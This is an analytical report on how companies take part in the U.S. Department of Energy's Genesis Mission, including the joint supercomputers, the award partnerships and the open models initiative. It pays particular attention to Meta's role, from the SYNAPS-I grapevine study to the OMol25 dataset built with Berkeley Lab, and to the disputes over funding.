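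DOE normally orders a supercomputer several years ahead and pays the manufacturer for it. The new machines follow a different model. When DOE announced the AMD partnership in October 2025, Reuters reported that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, DOE would host them, and both would share the computing power. This arrangement gets the laboratory new chips sooner and with less money up front, and gives the company a site with power and cooling, as well as a prominent scientific customer.

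This binds the company and DOE much more tightly than an MOU does, because the company cannot easily take back 10,000 installed processors and DOE cannot easily replace them. The important terms are how they divide the computing time, who pays for electricity and repairs, and who owns the machine at the end. DOE's slides list the partners but not these terms.

Meta is not involved in the three new machines. SYNAPS-I ran SAM 3 and DINOv3 for the grapevine study on Perlmutter and Polaris, which DOE's computing centres already had, so it did not need the new machines. They could help if researchers at many beamlines wanted to label scans at the same time.

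### Company partners in the competitive awards

In the open competition, DOE funds the research teams. DOE required large teams applying for a Phase II award to include a private partner but only encouraged small teams to find one, according to Wilkinson. Companies were the most common type of institution in the July awards.

Genesis partners had to provide "letters of commitment", which Lockwood describes as legally binding. A company that signs one has to supply the staff, data or computing it offered if the project goes ahead. By contrast, the "letters of support" that scientists often attach to proposals express a company's interest without promising anything. DOE pays the lead organisation, which then shares the money with its partners under the terms of the award.

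The particle accelerator project, MOAT-Core, is probably an example, since Nvidia and AMD were among its partners at the seed stage. When DOE announced the project's Phase II award, it did not make clear whether those companies were still involved.

Phase I winners have until 17 December 2026 to apply for Phase II, although DOE may move the date. Those who apply would presumably need a private partner too. Using SAM 3 would not satisfy this requirement, because downloading a model does not commit Meta to do anything for the project.

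### The Genesis Open Models Initiative

Of the ways companies can take part, the Genesis Open Models Initiative looks most like Meta's own approach. The Department of Energy (2026) launched it on 7 August 2026 to produce open-weight models for materials, fusion, biology and other sciences. The first, Genesis-Science-1, is a joint project with Arcee, an American company that builds open-weight language models. Arcee's largest model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters.

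On the initiative's website, which Argonne hosts, the Department of Energy (2026) asks universities, laboratories and companies for material to train and test models. This includes scientific text and computer code for the main training, as well as worked examples by experts and tasks with answers that a program can check for later training and testing. Organisations can also offer complete open-weight models for others to adapt.

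Contributors propose their own terms of use. DOE checks each offer for scientific fit, legal rights, expert support and technical compatibility, then chooses with advice from universities, laboratories and companies. Selected contributors get early access to test the models and credit in the technical report. DOE mentions no payment to contributors, and its launch notices do not cover what Arcee receives or who pays for the computing.

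Under the first schedule, applicants had one week from the launch to offer material for the main training, and those selected had to deliver it two weeks later. This short schedule favoured organisations with a clean, well-documented dataset ready to send. DOE expects new deadlines every three months.

Arcee was the only partner DOE listed. Meta could in principle offer its vision models, but DOE asks for models with "transparent provenance", and Meta has not released the Instagram images it used to train DINOv3. The licence restrictions on military and nuclear work could also be an obstacle. Muse Glimmer, the small language model that Meta released under a permissive licence in the same month, would avoid the licence problem.

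### Looking for Meta's name

Meta's name does not appear in any of the published lists of Genesis partners, but DOE has not published a complete and current list:

| Record | Date | Organisations named | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the first MOUs | December 2025 | All 24 | Absent |
| DOE's partner page | June 2026 | 66 | Absent |
| Announcement of $800 million in commitments | July 2026 | None | Cannot tell |
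| DOE's partner page, later version | August 2026 | None | Cannot tell |
| Press reports on the $2.4 billion | October 2026 | Five of 11 | Not among the five |

The Department of Energy's June page listed 66 partner organisations, including chip makers, mining companies, electricity suppliers and two other providers of open models, IBM and Nvidia. The department had removed the names by August. In July, RTI International named a few consortium members, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, but did not name Meta.

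Absence from a list does not prove that a company has no agreement. Anthropic signed one of the first MOUs, was missing from the June page, and pledged $150 million in October. Meta could likewise have an unlisted agreement, or be one of the six partners not named in press reports on the October pledges. But Meta had every reason to mention a formal partnership in its July post and did not, so most likely it had none at the time.

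Meta also has an indirect connection to the consortium through Scale AI, a member in which it bought a 49% stake in 2025. The stake does not make Meta a member, and Scale AI's membership has no apparent link to SAM 3 or DINOv3.

A company's models can be used in a federal project without the company joining the programme. In SYNAPS-I, a laboratory employee could accept the licence and download the files. DOE paid for everything after that, including staff, labels and computing. Meta says the laboratory team fine-tuned and ran both models. Meta did not have to sign an MOU, supply credits or promise support, and DOE did not have to give it any data.

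This also means that much of the executive order's section on partnerships does not apply. DOE has to vet collaborators who want access to federal data and computers, but Meta needs neither. The rules on inventions do matter, but their effect is limited because DOE's invention policy for the Genesis Mission cannot change the terms of Meta's licence.

The Secretary's annual report to the president, the first of which was due by 24 November 2026, also has to cover the scope and results of public-private partnerships. Even a thorough report could leave out Meta, because downloading its models under a standard licence might not count as a partnership. To know how much it relies on outside models, DOE would need a separate inventory of the ones its projects use.

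### A dataset that Meta and Berkeley Lab built together

Meta and Berkeley Lab have worked together far more closely on chemistry. In May 2025, six months before the Genesis Mission began, they released Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a dataset for training AI models to predict how molecules behave. It contains more than 100 million calculations, each giving the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on every atom, which together determine how the atoms move.

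The calculations use density functional theory, a standard method in quantum chemistry that estimates these quantities from the distribution of electrons. It is accurate enough for much chemical research but slow, especially for large molecules. A neural network trained on the results can make similar predictions thousands of times faster, so chemists can run longer simulations of bigger systems, such as the liquid inside a battery.

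Scientists from Meta and Berkeley Lab co-led the project, and colleagues at universities and other laboratories contributed. Meta provided about six billion processor-hours of computing, an average of around 60 hours per calculation. Much of it ran on servers that were otherwise idle.

Meta's computing contribution is also hard to value. At an assumed list price of one to five cents per processor-hour, it would be worth $60 million to $300 million, comparable with the pledges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The extra cost to Meta was probably much lower, because it already owned the servers. The Genesis totals don't include the contribution, because OMol25 predates the mission.

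OMol25 is a research collaboration. Meta contributed staff and computing to a shared scientific product, and both organisations decided what it should contain. For SYNAPS-I, the laboratories worked out how to apply Meta's general-purpose models to X-ray scans. On the public evidence, Meta is a supplier to that project, which it does not charge and to which it has no further obligations. Meta did not mention OMol25 in its July post, although it would have been much stronger evidence of a partnership with Berkeley Lab.

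### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Lockwood argues that much of the Genesis money is existing funding under a new name. As he understands it, DOE took the $293 million for the competitive awards from its offices' existing research budgets, and those offices then had to compete to get it back.

He makes a similar point about the $320 million that DOE announced in December 2025. The package included $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific computing programme, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego. If DOE would have spent both sums anyway, about 30% of the package was relabelled existing funding.

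In a November 2026 interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. In June he said that Congress had to appropriate more money for research and pass a bipartisan law to make the Genesis Mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

Both sides could be partly right. Suppose an office used to give a materials group $500,000 for general research and now gives it the same amount for materials research with AI. The group's funding has not fallen, and DOE can fairly say that the money stayed in materials science. But the group can no longer spend it on an experiment that does not need AI, and another group with no use for AI may get nothing. To settle the matter, DOE would have to publish what each office spent on ordinary grants before and after the programme began, with the Genesis awards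 shown separately.

The $5 billion the White House announced does not settle it either, because an agency can fund a commitment from its existing budget.

Critics also say the programme's aims are hard to reconcile with the administration's cuts to other federal science agencies, Axios reported. In Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, describes the Genesis Mission as one part of a larger federal research portfolio and no substitute for the work of other agencies. This seems right, because SYNAPS-I relied on years of plant science, some of it by a researcher at the Department of Agriculture, to identify which vessels were worth looking at.

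The funding dispute affects SYNAPS-I but not Meta directly. The project's money probably came from ModCon's $30 million in the December package. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that most of that package went to national laboratories, and there is no sign that Meta received any of it. If anything, free models reduced the cost. A botanist whose grant was cut to pay for SYNAPS-I would still have a legitimate complaint about DOE's priorities, though not about Meta.

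### Suppliers who are also partners

A laboratory that builds its software around one company's cloud service may find it hard to leave, because moving to another would take months of work. The service is free while the credits last, but once they run out the laboratory has to pay or move. Companies know this, and free credits are a common way to win customers.

DOE has some protection because it has MOUs with several competing suppliers, requires products that run on different hardware, and is building one joint machine with AMD chips and two with Nvidia chips. The open models initiative should help too, since a laboratory can move an open-weight model from one computer to another. None of this does much for a team that has written all its software for one company's tools, so the details of each project matter more than the number of partners.

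Taking part in several ways could also give a company conflicts of interest. It could help set data standards in a consortium working group, hear about a funding call through the same consortium, join a team that applies for the money, and then sell computing to other winners. Each step is legitimate by itself, but the company could steer standards or priorities towards its own products, perhaps without anyone intending it.

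DOE publicly advertised for people to judge the competitive proposals, which Lockwood calls highly unusual. He suspects that so many scientists had joined a proposal that few of the usual reviewers were free of conflicts of interest. The open call was a sensible response because it brought in people with no stake in the outcome. Lockwood does not allege that a company improperly influenced an award, but he finds it unclear what companies gain from joining these research teams. DOE could clarify this by publishing the terms of their participation.

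These problems largely do not apply to Meta. The company has no known seat in the consortium, no known role in choosing projects, and no paid service that SYNAPS-I would have to keep buying. The laboratories do depend on Meta's licence, but a supplier whose credit scheme expires has more power over its users than Meta does.

Meta benefited commercially because it could present a federal research project as evidence for its policy on open models. This benefit gives the company no influence over the research.

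### What the laboratories could not build alone

Supporters of the partnerships argue that companies have computing power and models that the laboratories could not produce quickly, or at all. Gil has been particularly vocal about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, according to Tech Policy Press, and told the outlet that "the only thing we don't have a luxury on is time". OpenAI told FedScoop that it wants more researchers to use the most advanced models alongside their existing tools, and that it expects faster progress in biology, energy and physics as a result.

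The case for models fits Meta well. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, the nine million processor-hours used for DINOv3 would cost $18 million to $27 million, close to ModCon's entire $30 million. The work would also occupy 10,000 such processors for more than five weeks. A laboratory would need the 1.7 billion images too, and no beamline project would have spent so much on pictures from the web when its own work concerns X-ray scans. Because Meta released the weights, the laboratories could start from the trained model and concentrate on a few dozen labelled slices.

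The case for computing hardly applies to Meta at all, because DOE supplied the machines for the grapevine runs.
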